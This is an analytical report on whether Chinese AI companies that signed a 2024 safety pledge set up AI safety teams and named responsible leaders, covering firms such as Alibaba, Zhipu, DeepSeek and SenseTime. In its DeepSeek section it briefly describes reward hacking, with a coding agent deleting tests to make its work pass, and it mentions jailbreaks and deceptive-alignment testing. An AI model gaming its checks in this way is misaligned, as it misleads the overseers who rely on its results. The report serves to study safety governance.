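The four findings are hard to apply to Alibaba's committee, because it is older than the pledge but its work on model safety seems to have grown later. The launch article mentions algorithms and privacy. By the 2025 report, Alibaba listed model safety among the emerging risks it was addressing, and by the 2026 report its ethics review covered open-source weights.

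Alibaba's committee is better classed as "earlier" than as "new". Commitment I calls for a structure, and Alibaba already had one that dealt with AI, which it probably founded in 2022. Calling it "new" would credit the pledge with creating it. One could still argue for "new" because a committee that checks privacy and fairness differs in practice from one that reviews model weights before release. The new rules and the inspections should be recorded separately, since Alibaba added them after it signed.

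Some of the growth may have come before the pledge. Alibaba phased in attack testing at some point between April 2024 and March 2025, and almost nine of those twelve months preceded the pledge. The open-source review first appears in the 2026 report but could be older. The AI safety rules are the clearest case of growth after the pledge, because Alibaba reports them as new in the year that began in April 2025.

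Even those rules may have had causes other than the pledge. In the same period Alibaba had to prepare for the new national standard on generative AI, the draft ethics measures of August 2025 and the amended Cybersecurity Law. It was also releasing models fast enough to give any company reason to write more rules.

Better evidence that the pledge caused the change could take several forms:

- **A reference in the documents.** The new rules, or the minutes of the meeting that approved them, might cite the pledge or CAICT's request for implementation details.
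- **Close timing.** If Alibaba adopted the rules in June 2025, a few weeks before the disclosures, the disclosures would be a plausible trigger. March 2026 would point more towards the new law. This evidence would be suggestive at best.
- **A feature that only the pledge requires.** An executive with the title of AI safety leader would be a good example. The open-source review is the nearest thing at Alibaba, because Commitment I mentions open-source releases, but Alibaba gives a practical reason of its own for it.
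- **A comparison with companies that did not sign.** If signatories adopted such rules in 2025 and similar developers outside the pledge did not, the pledge would be a more likely cause. If both groups did so, regulation or the market would explain it better.

Alibaba's 2025 ESG report is weak evidence against the pledge as the main cause. It mentions the signature in a passage on building consensus with outside experts and industry, and notes that the commitments cover "safety team building", but it doesn't connect any team or committee to them. A company would normally use an ESG report to take credit for keeping a promise, so the omission is some evidence. The pledge may still have added pressure or helped staff argue internally for new rules, which public reports would rarely show.

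For Alibaba, the finding is "earlier" for the structure and "claimed" for the leader.

### Tencent

CAICT attributes only one governance body for AI safety to Tencent, and gives no name, head, reporting line or date for it. Tencent helped with the report, so the statement is not independent confirmation.

The report names one Tencent team that works on AI security, Zhuque Lab (朱雀实验室). The lab developed AI Infra Guard, a tool that checks the software AI systems run on. It can examine 30 kinds of AI component, identify the frameworks a system uses and look for vulnerabilities in them.

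Tencent also monitors vulnerabilities with an inventory of the components in its AI systems. If researchers find a flaw in a popular program for running language models, Tencent's engineers can look up which systems contain that program and repair those first, without searching every server.

This is cybersecurity work, and it bears more on Commitment IV, which concerns infrastructure, than on Commitment I. A vulnerability scanner can show that an outsider could break into the server that runs a model, but it does not test whether the model would help someone plan an attack. The lab may or may not be part of the governance organisation that CAICT mentions.

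The law very probably required Tencent to have an ethics committee from December 2023, so Tencent's structure may well be older than the pledge. No dated source confirms this, so this report rates the structure as "claimed". CAICT mentions no responsible leader at Tencent, and whether the company has one remains open.

A Tencent report or announcement from before December 2024 that described the body and its work on AI would change the finding to "earlier". If it also named the executive in charge, it would settle who leads the body.

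### Baidu

CAICT's report does not name a safety team, committee or officer at Baidu. The statement about Tencent and Alibaba ends with 等企业 ("and other companies"), which could include Baidu, but the text does not make this clear.

Baidu offers its Ernie models to the public, so its legal position on ethics committees resembles Tencent's. If Baidu set up a committee on time, the finding would be "earlier". If it did so late, such as in 2025, the finding would be "new", but overdue legal compliance would explain the committee just as well as the pledge would.

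Baidu's safety structure and its leader are both still unclear. Baidu's ESG report for 2023 would be the most useful source, because any committee listed there predates the pledge and so cannot be a result of it.

### Ant Group

Ant signed the pledge separately from Alibaba, whose ESG reports do not list Ant among its businesses. Alibaba's ethics committee is therefore not evidence of how Ant has carried out the pledge, despite the companies' close historical ties.

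According to CAICT, Ant built a "safety fence" for its AI assistant, Zhixiaobao. The fence detects forbidden content, identifies the user's intent, analyses emotion and sorts conversations by topic. CAICT also reports that Ant worked with Tsinghua University and Nanyang Technological University on a way to find contaminated entries in a language model's vocabulary, so that developers can remove harmful material from training data.

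In December 2024 Ant Group's technology arm, Ant Digital Technologies, presented a system that detects AI face-swapping in financial services. CAICT reports that it was more than 98% accurate on several test datasets. Work on the system must have begun before the pledge, made that same month, because a company can hardly develop and test such a product in a few weeks.

These projects cover content, data quality and fraud. They show that Ant employs people with relevant skills who could serve as the in-house specialists that Commitment I requires, but not who directs those people or whether one body is responsible for the risks of all Ant's models. The engineers who built the face-swapping detector, for example, protect banks from other people's AI and may have no role in checking Ant's models.

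It remains unclear whether Ant has an organisational structure for AI safety or a leader responsible for it. A product or a research paper would not settle either question, because Commitment I concerns how the company organises responsibility.

### ByteDance

Only ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, signed the commitments, so the question of who is responsible for safety needs separate answers for Volcano Engine, the wider group, and Seed, the team that develops the group's AI models. The wider group runs consumer services such as the news app Toutiao.

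The evidence in CAICT's report concerns the wider group. In February 2025 Toutiao, a service outside the company that signed the pledge, published a review of its content moderation in 2024. It had blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI items and penalised more than 7.81 million near-duplicate posts. This work takes considerable staff and software, but it deals with what users post and does not assess the models that produce AI content. Nearly all of the work was also done before the pledge.

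CAICT names no safety structure at Volcano Engine or Seed. Seed matters more for model safety because the people who train a model can test it early and change it. On a strict reading of Commitment I, however, a safety team at Seed would not count for Volcano Engine if the two are separate companies. On a looser reading, it would count if Seed's testers examined the models Volcano Engine sells and could raise problems with its managers.

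Alibaba's practice supports the lenient reading. The list of signatories names Alibaba (China), but Alibaba's ESG report says "we signed" the Commitments and defines "we" as the listed parent company. Alibaba therefore treats the signature as the whole group's. If ByteDance did the same, a safety body anywhere in its group with authority over its models could count.

Without such a statement, a ByteDance structure should count only for the part of the group it belongs to. A group-level ethics committee would show that Volcano Engine had met Commitment I only if its remit included the cloud business. The findings for Volcano Engine, the group and Seed all remain open.

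## DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI after the pledge

Zhipu has the fullest public record of the four model start-ups that signed the pledge. It has told a foreign non-profit its safety team's name, size and remit, but not when it set the team up or who runs it, so the finding is "claimed". The finding for DeepSeek is "none found". The findings for MiniMax and 01.AI remain open because the evidence covers little more than what they signed.

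The July 2025 disclosures do little to distinguish the four companies. At least thirteen of the seventeen original signatories took part, so if the absences were random, about three of these four would have an entry. Start-ups may be more likely than large groups to skip such an exercise because they have fewer people to write the answers, and since up to four signatories may have been absent, all four of these companies could have stayed out.

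### What Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute

The red-lines statement and the Seoul signature, both older than the pledge, do not show that Zhipu had a safety team by then.

Surveys provide better evidence. Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, and some of its answers changed considerably. The institute published the 2025 answers (Future of Life Institute, 2025), with the one on outside testing on a separate sheet (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

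| Question | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety teams | Declined to answer, as "company confidential" | A "Safety Center" with ten or more technical staff |
| Safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | None published |
| Outside testing before release | Some, partly before broad use inside the company | None commissioned |
| Training a model to be good at dangerous tasks, as a test | Biological, chemical, cyber-offence, persuasion, "political" | Deceptive alignment or autonomy only |
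| Emergency response | Written plan, named incident commander, round-the-clock duty roster | The same, plus a live drill in the past year |
| Plan for keeping human-level AI under control | Exists, but unpublished because its models are not at that level | Exists, but unpublished because the field is too uncertain |

In the second survey, Zhipu disclosed more about its team, but its answers on almost everything else were less reassuring. The published answers do not include a reason for the changes. Different staff may have filled in the forms, or the company may have understood the questions better the second time. The 2026 question on outside testing listed GLM-4.6 as Zhipu's model, so the answer may not cover later models.

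Zhipu's refusal to describe its safety team in July 2025 is a little odd, because CAICT had asked every signatory for the structure of its safety team by March of that year. Zhipu may have been willing to give this information to CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, but not to a foreign campaign group. If so, CAICT's files have better information about the team than any public source.

### The Safety Center

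In its late 2025 answer, Zhipu listed three teams with 20 to 30 technical staff, including a team for post-training. Its newer answer, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, listed one Safety Center with "10+" technical staff. Zhipu may not have cut staff, because "10+" is a minimum and the company may have stopped counting its post-training engineers.

It is also unclear whether the Safety Center is a new body. The name does not appear in the late 2025 answer, which might suggest that Zhipu created the Center in between, but it could equally be the old safety team under a new name. Nobody has published a date for a creation or a renaming, so the finding can be no stronger than "claimed".

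The survey asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking research, and Zhipu classed all of the Center's work as product safety. That work includes preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), building classifiers that filter unsafe text, and controlling safety while the product is online. The Center's staff could well be the specialists that Commitment I requires, if they also assess risks. As described, their work does not cover the risks of weapons or loss of control.

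Someone at Zhipu does test for severe risks, though, if its other survey answers are accurate. In task-specific fine-tuning, a developer deliberately trains a copy of its model to do something dangerous, such as designing a biological agent, to see how capable a hostile user could make it. The test is particularly useful for a company that publishes its weights, because hostile users can fine-tune the model themselves. In 2025 Zhipu claimed to have done this in five areas, including "political", which it wrote in because the survey did not list it. The company did not explain what a politically dangerous model would do, but its answer groups political risk with biological and chemical weapons, as the word *anquan* also can.

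Zhipu's 2025 list had five areas, including biology, chemistry and cyber-offence. By 2026 it had only one, deceptive alignment or autonomy, a severe risk that was not on the 2025 list. Zhipu does not say which team ran the tests in either year.

### Who leads safety at Zhipu

No answer in either survey names a person responsible for AI safety or describes to whom the Safety Center reports. The closest is the "named incident commander" in the emergency plan, which is the survey's wording for an option Zhipu ticked. An incident commander takes charge after something has gone wrong, for example by withdrawing a faulty model within twelve hours. That role fits the accountability clause in Commitment IV better than the responsible leader in Commitment I, who is also supposed to manage risk before an incident. The same person could hold both roles, but Zhipu has not claimed that.

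Zhipu's stock exchange filings are the most likely place to find a safety leader. Chang of the *South China Morning Post* reports that the company has traded in Hong Kong since early January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Listed companies publish annual reports, which would normally mention a director or committee responsible for AI safety or ethics. Based on the survey answers alone, the finding for the leader is "none found".

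Zhipu scores two out of five on the rubric for Commitment I, for a named team and a remit that covers AI models. It gets no points for a leader, a baseline or a risk process that runs from development through deployment. Alibaba scores four. But Zhipu claims to have tested for named severe harms, and Alibaba's reports do not clearly describe such tests, so Alibaba's better explanation of its organisation does not clearly mean that it does more about dangerous capabilities.

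### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Zhipu said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the public release of the weights by two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company planned to test and strengthen its controls in that time. Vetted security partners also evaluated the model during the delay, according to the news article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu published the model's scores on two benchmarks of hacking ability, CyberGym and ExploitBench.

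This is the best evidence so far that safety work at a signatory can affect a release. It clearly meets two of the three conditions for work on severe risks, a named harm and influence on release. The benchmark scores probably partly meet the third, a measure of capability without safeguards, because they measure how well the model attacks software rather than how often it refuses to.

This also differs from the survey, in which Zhipu reported no outside testing before release. Either the company improved its practice within a few months or it treats a model with strong hacking skills as a special case.

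The delay offers limited protection. Zhipu fixed its length in advance, which allowed time for repairs but did not make the release depend on what the tests found. The protection is also temporary, because once the weights are out, anyone can download GLM-5.3 and try to train away whatever controls Zhipu added. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. The delay's lasting benefit may be mostly the head start it gave defenders.

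The delay also does not identify a responsible leader, so the finding on Commitment I does not change. It does show that Zhipu did safety work and that the work had an effect. Somebody at the company had the authority to postpone a commercially important launch, which is more than the pledge requires of a responsible leader. But that person may have been the chief executive, the head of the Safety Center or a product manager worried about bad publicity.

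### DeepSeek

DeepSeek signed the alliance's pledge but not the Seoul Commitments, so of the two promises, only Commitment I applies to it. It did not answer either of the two surveys that Zhipu answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that xAI and Mistral did not respond in 2026 either.

A company's failure to respond is weak evidence that it lacks a safety team. A sheet from the July 2025 edition, published by the Future of Life Institute, also records no response from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, and Anthropic plainly had safety teams at the time. But those companies had published enough elsewhere for the institute to describe their arrangements. The stronger evidence against DeepSeek is that the institute found no framework from it, and the experts gave it no credit for a dedicated safety team.

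There is better evidence that DeepSeek does some safety work. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered how the company mitigates "agentic reward hacking". Reward hacking happens when a model in training finds a way to score well without doing the task. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Safety researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat its graders may become hard to supervise once it is more capable.

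But a company would want to fix the problem even if it had no interest in safety, because an agent that deletes tests is bad at programming and customers will notice. The engineers who train the model would naturally do this work, so a company could do it without a safety team or anyone designated to lead one. The same issue of Concordia's newsletter reported a new safety department at ByteDance, which is much closer to the kind of evidence Commitment I calls for, because it concerns how a company assigns responsibility.

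Outside tests are even weaker evidence of an internal safety structure. ChinAI reports that CAICT's July 2025 evaluation covered two DeepSeek models and four Zhipu models, but it could have taken place even if DeepSeek employed no safety specialists.

Several kinds of document could fill the gap, and they would not all be worth the same:

- A technical report with a chapter on safety evaluation would show that DeepSeek tested a model, and perhaps for what. It would count towards a structure only if it credited a named group.
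- A job advertisement for a safety researcher would show that the company wanted one. If the advertisement placed the job in an existing safety department, it would support "claimed".
- A staff page, interview or filing that named the head of AI safety would settle the question of the leader. If it dated from before December 2024, the finding would be "earlier".

DeepSeek presumably has the network security officer that Chinese law requires, but no source shows that the job extends to AI models. The finding for both a safety structure and its leader is "none found". This finding rests mainly on the institute's search and describes only the public record, so a single dated document could overturn it.

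### MiniMax

MiniMax makes multimodal models and chatbots that play characters, according to MLex, and both Alibaba and Tencent have invested in it. But Alibaba's ethics committee has authority over Alibaba's businesses, and a shareholder's committee would count toward MiniMax's safety commitment only if it reviewed MiniMax's models.

Because MiniMax offers character chatbots, its safety team ought to cover a risk CAICT describes, in which AI systems detect people's emotional needs, keep them talking and gradually draw them away from real relationships. A team that only filtered banned words would miss this, because every message in a harmful conversation might be acceptable on its own. The team would have to look at how users behave over weeks, and at whether a character encourages a distressed teenager to stay online.

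Chinese rules now push companies in the same direction as the pledge. In January 2026 the internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services, which CAICT calls the first systematic rules for AI companionship. The final rules have been in force since July. If MiniMax announced a safety team this year, the finding would be "new", but the companion rules would explain it at least as well as the pledge it signed in 2024.

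The company's structure, its leader and the reporting line between them are still unclear. As with Zhipu, any prospectus or annual report would be the first thing to check, because it must describe the company's management and main risks.

### 01.AI

Kai-fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive, founded 01.AI. In February 2025, MLex described the company as specialising in open-source language models. The pledge would apply differently to 01.AI if it no longer trained frontier models and instead built products on other developers' models.

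Commitment I would still bind 01.AI if it built products on another company's model. The text covers risk management "throughout the entire AI development and deployment life cycle", and putting a model into a product is deployment. If 01.AI sold law firms a contract-checking assistant that ran on another laboratory's open model, it would need a responsible leader, specialists and a baseline, and Commitment II would require tests before release.

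The specialists could do less. CAICT observes that companies building on another developer's model usually do not know enough about its data, framework and parameters to control it directly. They can add a knowledge base or a filter afterwards, but they cannot effectively prevent risks that come from inside the model. In the law-firm example, a filter could catch invented case citations but could not reveal that the original developer had trained on poisoned data. The leader's most important decision would probably be which model to buy or download, a choice Commitment I does not mention.

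The Seoul promises would shrink much further, because they concern the most capable general-purpose models. A company that no longer built such models could reasonably argue that it had no severe-risk thresholds to set, though withdrawing or publishing a short statement explaining why would be more straightforward. It could not make the same argument about the pledge.

It is unclear whether 01.AI still trains frontier models or has any safety structure. A company that moved from research to selling software might remain a signatory on both lists long after the people who could have carried out its commitments had left.

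### Whether the Chinese signatories have kept the Seoul promise

Elmgren and colleagues judged that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, and this was still true of Zhipu in mid-2026. When asked about the status of its safety framework, Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

The Future of Life Institute sheet that lists Zhipu's framework as published has the same wording as Zhipu's reply to the July 2025 survey. So the main evidence that Zhipu had partly kept its promise was very probably Zhipu's own account, which the company has since contradicted. Zhipu may have counted a general statement of principles as a framework in 2025 and applied a stricter standard the following year.

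Zhipu might have an internal framework. In both surveys it said it has a policy of notifying the regulator about "unacceptable-risk" models, which the survey question defines as models that the company's own framework bars from deployment. A company can hardly have such a policy without having decided, at least roughly, what counts as unacceptable. If Zhipu has set that threshold, it could serve as the risk baseline required by Commitment I, since the Chinese pledge does not require companies to publish their baselines. Leaving the framework unpublished would still break the Seoul promise.

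MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the Paris summit, which left them very little time to meet the original deadline. That excuses them for February 2025 but not for the twenty months since. The latest evidence on the two companies is Elmgren and colleagues' judgement, which is a year old. Neither should be counted as having complied unless it has published a framework.

Companies outside China have also failed to meet the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published frontier AI safety policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories have not. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a red line. If Zhipu publishes a framework in 2027, it will have less strict examples to copy than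 it would have had in 2024.

Zhipu has not published a framework, so it has not named a person responsible for its models in one. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the same is true of MiniMax and 01.AI.

### Whether a founder can be the responsible leader

A small laboratory could argue that when a few hundred people work in one building and the founder approves every release, the founder is already responsible for safety in practice, and an official title would add only paperwork.

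The argument has some merit. The founder of a start-up can stop a launch with one message, while a safety manager at a large group may struggle to get an answer from another division. CAICT's worry that small departments cannot get large groups to act hardly applies to start-ups. A founder would also be more powerful than Commitment I requires its leader to be, since it sets no minimum rank.

The CAICT text allows a founder to be the responsible officer, but the company has to make that decision and let people know. The text uses the verb 明确, "to make clear", so a founder's ultimate responsibility for everything in a start-up is not enough. Otherwise, every company with a chief executive would meet this element without doing anything.

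An engineer might discover, the evening before a release, that a new model will write working attack code if asked in Vietnamese. If the company has told its staff that the founder handles AI safety, the engineer knows whom to call. If the company has merely assumed it, the engineer may instead tell the head of training, who has been working towards the launch for six months and may decide that the problem can wait for the next version. An internal memo naming the founder, which need not be public, would be enough to satisfy Commitment I.

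A founder cannot replace the specialists, though, because the commitment separately requires a professional team inside the company to assess risks. A founder who approves releases without anyone to test the models is only guessing at the risks. The text sets no minimum size, so a start-up could comply with very few people. In the July 2025 survey, the American frontier developer xAI reported three people in AI safety engineering and one in product safety. Four specialists would probably satisfy the wording of Commitment I, but a year later the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI.

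The arrangement also has a weakness, because the founder usually wants the release more than anyone else. A start-up's founder may have to raise money on the strength of the next model and also judge whether it is safe to release. There is a milder version of this problem at Alibaba, where the chief technology officer chairs the ethics committee.

The argument has a limited effect on the findings for these four companies. Zhipu is a listed company with a board, so it can no longer rely on informal arrangements. The founders of DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI may each have formally taken on the role, which would meet the leader element. But a private understanding inside a laboratory gives outsiders no evidence they can date, so until a company states that its founder holds the role, its finding cannot be raised even to "claimed".

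## Telecoms, hardware, security and applied AI companies after the pledge

Of the remaining eight signatories, only SenseTime has a well-documented safety structure, an AI ethics committee it set up almost five years before the pledge. CAICT's January 2026 report names no AI safety body at Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, 360, iFlytek, Megvii or 4Paradigm. The findings for these seven remain open because recording "none found" would also require searching their annual and ESG reports.

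The July 2025 disclosures help little. If only signatories took part, at most four of the original seventeen signatories stayed out, so at least four of these eight companies disclosed something. The disclosures are on a public website, but CAICT's report does not match them to companies.

### SenseTime

SenseTime set up its Committee of AI Ethics and Governance in January 2020, according to a company press release, and its *Sustainability Report 2024* also gives 2020 as the founding year. In 2024 the company revised the committee's charter and its internal rules on AI ethics.

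SenseTime reviews the ethics of its products in three stages. When a project starts, reviewers identify and grade its risks and set requirements for controlling them. Before release, they check that developers have met those requirements. After release, SenseTime visits customers regularly to check whether any ethical problems have appeared in use.

Suppose a team wanted to launch a tool like one SenseTime sells, which turns a one-minute video of a person into a digital presenter. The reviewers might grade impersonation as a high risk and require proof that the person had agreed. Before launch, they would check that the upload page asked for this proof. After launch, they would look for presenters made from videos of strangers when they visited customers.

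An outside auditor examined SenseTime's ethics rules, review platform, individual reviews and review standards in 2024. SenseTime does not describe the findings and says only that it will improve the process in line with the auditor's advice. The AIIA's working group on science and technology ethics named SenseTime an outstanding member for 2024. The award is little evidence of the quality of SenseTime's ethics work, but it suggests that the alliance knew about that work when it collected signatures for the pledge.

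SenseTime's ethics reviews continued after the pledge. Its 2025 sustainability report includes an AI ethics risk review in the company's product security process, and the chairman's letter lists ethics reviews among the year's work. This is indirect evidence, but it suggests the committee was very probably still active in 2025. The company also reports taking part in more than 80 AI ethics standards, up from 34 a year earlier. The increase may reflect a change in counting, and the figure measures work outside the company.

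Several other bodies at SenseTime deal with AI safety or oversee those that do.

| Body | What it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics and Governance Committee | Ethics of AI products | January 2020 |
| Information Security Management Committee | Information security, content safety, product safety | Not given |
| Generative AI product safety working group, under the security committee | Safety of generative AI products | Not given |
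| Sustainability Committee, under a board committee | Environmental and social matters, including AI ethics | January 2024 |

The working group most closely matches the "safety team" in Commitment I because its name covers both generative AI and safety. But it has no start date, so on its own it would support only a finding of "claimed". The ethics committee is the better basis for the finding because it has a date and its reviews cover AI products.

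SenseTime divides this work between an ethics line and a security line, much as Alibaba does, and an AI product passes through both. The product security process includes the ethics review alongside checks on personal data and product design. It is less clear which line would prevail if the ethics reviewers objected to a product that the security staff had passed.

#### Who answers for AI safety at SenseTime

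SenseTime's nearest equivalent to a responsible leader is the chair of its Information Security Management Committee. The heads of the company's main departments sit on the committee, so the chair can reach the whole company. This partly addresses CAICT's concern about small safety departments in large groups. SenseTime does not give the chair's name or date of appointment, and the title refers to information security, not AI.

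The Corporate Governance Committee of SenseTime's board oversees environmental and social matters, and the company's strategy for these includes AI ethics. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* lists Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar of public policy, as the committee's chair. As an independent non-executive director, Xue supervises the managers but does not run the safety work, so he is not the leader that Commitment I describes.

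#### Which risks SenseTime reviews

SenseTime's ethics risk index focuses on privacy, data security and unbiased algorithms. In 2025 the company upgraded its tests of generative products for harmful content and resistance to attack, and it does a full safety assessment before launch. None of these descriptions mentions severe harms such as help with weapons.

That focus is reasonable for much of SenseTime's business. The company supplies face verification for hundreds of government self-service terminals in Shanghai. It also supplies gates that let registered travellers walk through a Hong Kong checkpoint without stopping. The main dangers are mistaken identity and misuse of personal data, which an ethics committee can review well.

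The focus is less adequate for SenseNova, the company's general model family. SenseTime claims that SenseNova V6.5 Pro ranked first in China and second in the world, behind Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, on one 2025 benchmark of models that process images and text. If the model is that capable, SenseTime should also test what it could help a malicious user do.

#### A group that is breaking up

SenseTime is separating several businesses, including cars, home robots, medical AI and retail, from its core and giving each its own chief executive. Its full-time staff fell 34%, from 3,756 in 2024 to 2,472 in 2025, presumably in part because of these separations.

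SenseTime's liver-surgery planning system had assisted in more than 400 complex operations by the end of 2025, and an error in it could injure a patient. If SenseTime's medical business answers to its own chief executive, a safety leader at the parent company may have little control over it, and the business might need a responsible leader of its own. SenseTime's sustainability report covers its subsidiaries, but that does not show that the ethics committee reviews the products of every separated business.

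On the five-point rubric for Commitment I, SenseTime scores four if the security committee's chair counts as a leader, and three if not. It has published a named structure, a remit that covers AI, and a process that runs from the start of a project through customer use. It loses a point because it describes how reviewers grade risks but sets no minimum standard.

For SenseTime, the finding is "earlier" for the structure and "claimed" for the leader.

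### China Mobile

China Mobile has issued the *China Mobile AI Safety Risk Work Guidelines* (中国移动人工智能安全风险工作指引), according to CAICT. The guidelines set out the risks in infrastructure and in providing and using AI services, and give guidance on "system architecture" (体系架构) and security strategy.

CAICT's description does not identify a responsible post or department. "System architecture" could equally refer to how the company organises its safety work or to the design of its technical systems. CAICT also gives no issue date for the guidelines, so they may predate the pledge.

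CAICT's report advises companies first to write operating rules and then to set up a specialised governance body. China Mobile is its example for the rules but is not among its examples of governance bodies. This is weak evidence that China Mobile has no such body. China Mobile helped with the report, so CAICT could easily have learned of one, but it may simply have spread its examples across companies.

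A rulebook can help even if no one is responsible for it. An engineer connecting a customer-service model to billing data, for example, could use it to look up the risks and required controls. But someone has to decide what to do when the rules don't fit the case or a manager wants an exception, and Commitment I calls for such a person.

China Mobile's Fujian subsidiary shows why the role would matter. It has built a system for running network security that combines small specialised models with large ones, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Jiutian, China Mobile's own model family. The large models interpret and reason about staff questions, and the small ones contribute security skills. The subsidiary also feeds in current lists of malicious addresses, viruses and vulnerabilities so staff can ask about them in ordinary language.

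China Mobile's use of AI for security does not show that anyone is responsible for the safety of the AI itself. It also exposes the company to risks from other signatories. If a DeepSeek model misjudged an attack, a responsible leader at China Mobile would need to ask DeepSeek how it tests its models, but there is no public record of a safety structure at DeepSeek that could handle the question.

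#### China Unicom, which did not sign

China Unicom, another state-owned operator, is not among the original seventeen signatories or the five later ones that Concordia AI named, but CAICT describes its controls in more detail than China Mobile's. China Unicom's company-wide rules define duties and set technical and operating requirements. It checks AI applications for data leaks, abuse of access rights and algorithm problems during deployment, training, use and retirement, and requires departments to fix what it finds.

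This is close to the life-cycle risk management in Commitment I, and China Unicom did it without signing the pledge. That makes it somewhat less likely that the pledge caused China Mobile's guidelines, because both operators may have been responding to the same pressure from regulators and business customers. But CAICT gives no dates for either company, so China Unicom could also have copied what signatories were doing.

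China Mobile has a documented set of rules, but the findings for its safety structure and its leader remain open.

### China Telecom's AI subsidiary

The only direct evidence about China Telecom's AI subsidiary is its signature on the commitments. Because the subsidiary signed and the parent did not, a group-level security office would count only if it was also responsible for the subsidiary's models. It is still unclear whether the subsidiary has a safety team or a responsible officer.

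### Huawei

Huawei trains its own Pangu models and has a senior officer for cybersecurity and privacy. CAICT's report does not establish whether that officer took on responsibility for AI models after the pledge or Huawei created a separate post.

China Unicom, Huawei and colleagues (2025) published the *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）*, a technical guide to AI safety governance, in July 2025. Huawei's case study presents customers with one part of AI safety, data protection. It describes a product that protects inference data (what users send to a running model and what comes back) and knowledge bases (documents that a company attaches to a model so that it can answer from them).

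According to the white paper, an attacker who gains access to a server can copy a model directly from memory, which bypasses the encryption on stored files. The attacker can also insert code that reads users' requests as they arrive. A knowledge base can leak through a software flaw or because an employee sends a confidential file to the wrong person.

These are real problems, and they suit Huawei's long experience in securing networks. But a product that protects a customer's documents does not show who inside the company decides whether a Pangu model is safe to release. The white paper's chapter on risk has the same emphasis. It covers infrastructure, data, models and applications, and warns that an AI agent may gradually drift from its original goal, but it does not discuss weapons.

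Comparing Huawei's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 would be the best way to check whether the officer's duties changed after the pledge. A separate head of AI safety would be the clearest sign of change, since Huawei could have met the requirement more easily by adding AI safety to the officer's existing duties.

The findings for Huawei's structure and leader remain open.

### 360

360 sells cybersecurity products, which can easily be mistaken for evidence about its own governance. The same white paper includes a "360 large-model security solution" among its industry cases. A bank might buy such a product to block malicious questions to its chatbot, but the sale would not show that 360 tests its own models or has made anyone responsible for them.

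The signatory is 360 Security Technology, while the white paper lists 360 Digital Security Technology Group as a co-author. The two evidently belong to the same business, but staff who build products at one company are not automatically a safety team for the other.

A security firm still has an advantage because it already employs people whose job is to attack software. 360 could meet the specialist element of Commitment I fairly easily by assigning some of them to its own models. A dated document recording this assignment would count as evidence, but a product brochure would not. The findings on 360's structure and leader remain open.

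### iFlytek

CAICT gives the example of iFlytek, which inspects the code of its model-training platform, the interface customers use to access its models, and its web administration pages. The company also runs simulated attacks on them. The testers look for flaws such as SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form, and for users who can reach functions they aren't authorized to use.

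This work falls under Commitment IV, on infrastructure. It suggests that iFlytek has security specialists, but CAICT does not state which department they belong to or whether they also assess how the models behave. The questions of how iFlytek's safety team is structured and who leads it remain open.

### Megvii and 4Paradigm

It is still unclear when any ethics committee at Megvii was founded and what its present status is. A committee founded before December 2024 that covered Megvii's computer-vision models would count as "earlier" even if it had since stopped meeting, but a dormant committee would not fulfil the promise.

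The only direct evidence about 4Paradigm is likewise its signature, and whether it has carried out the commitments remains unknown. Because it supplies AI software to businesses, it would need to show that its responsible leader is responsible for the systems it builds for customers as well as its own models.

### How these eight firms change the compliance rate

Most of these eight companies are not known mainly for general-purpose models, though SenseTime, iFlytek and China Mobile also have large models. Concordia AI named eight companies as examples of major Chinese developers that had signed, and Huawei was the only one from this group. No company in the group signed the Seoul Commitments, and the AI Safety Index grades none of them.

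Including telecoms, hardware, security and applied AI companies can raise or lower the compliance rate, depending on what counts as compliance. Operators, equipment makers and security firms had strong reasons to employ security staff long before the pledge, and Chinese law already required every signatory to have someone responsible for cybersecurity. If having that person is enough, all seventeen signatories complied on the day they signed, assuming they obeyed the law. None has yet been shown to comply if the pledge requires a new structure.

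| What counts | The other nine signatories | All seventeen |
|---|---|---|
| The cybersecurity officer required by law | 9 of 9 (100%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| An AI safety structure of any date, including "claimed" | 3 of 9 (33%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| The same, if all seven open firms in this group prove to have one | 3 of 9 (33%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| An AI safety structure dated before the pledge | 1 of 9 (11%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
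| A leader identified at least by post | 1 of 9 (11%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| An AI safety structure dated after the pledge | 0 of 9 | 0 of 17 |

The three companies in the second row are Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, and SenseTime is the fourth. Open findings count as zero in every row except the third. Findings on twelve of the seventeen structures are still open, so the low percentages partly reflect missing evidence and could rise considerably.

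The third row shows how the mix of signatories could mislead. If annual reports revealed that each of the seven open firms had an old committee or office that already covered AI, the apparent compliance rate would rise from 24% to 65%, although none of the seven would have changed anything because of the pledge. The higher rate would correctly count the firms that have a structure but overstate the pledge's effect.

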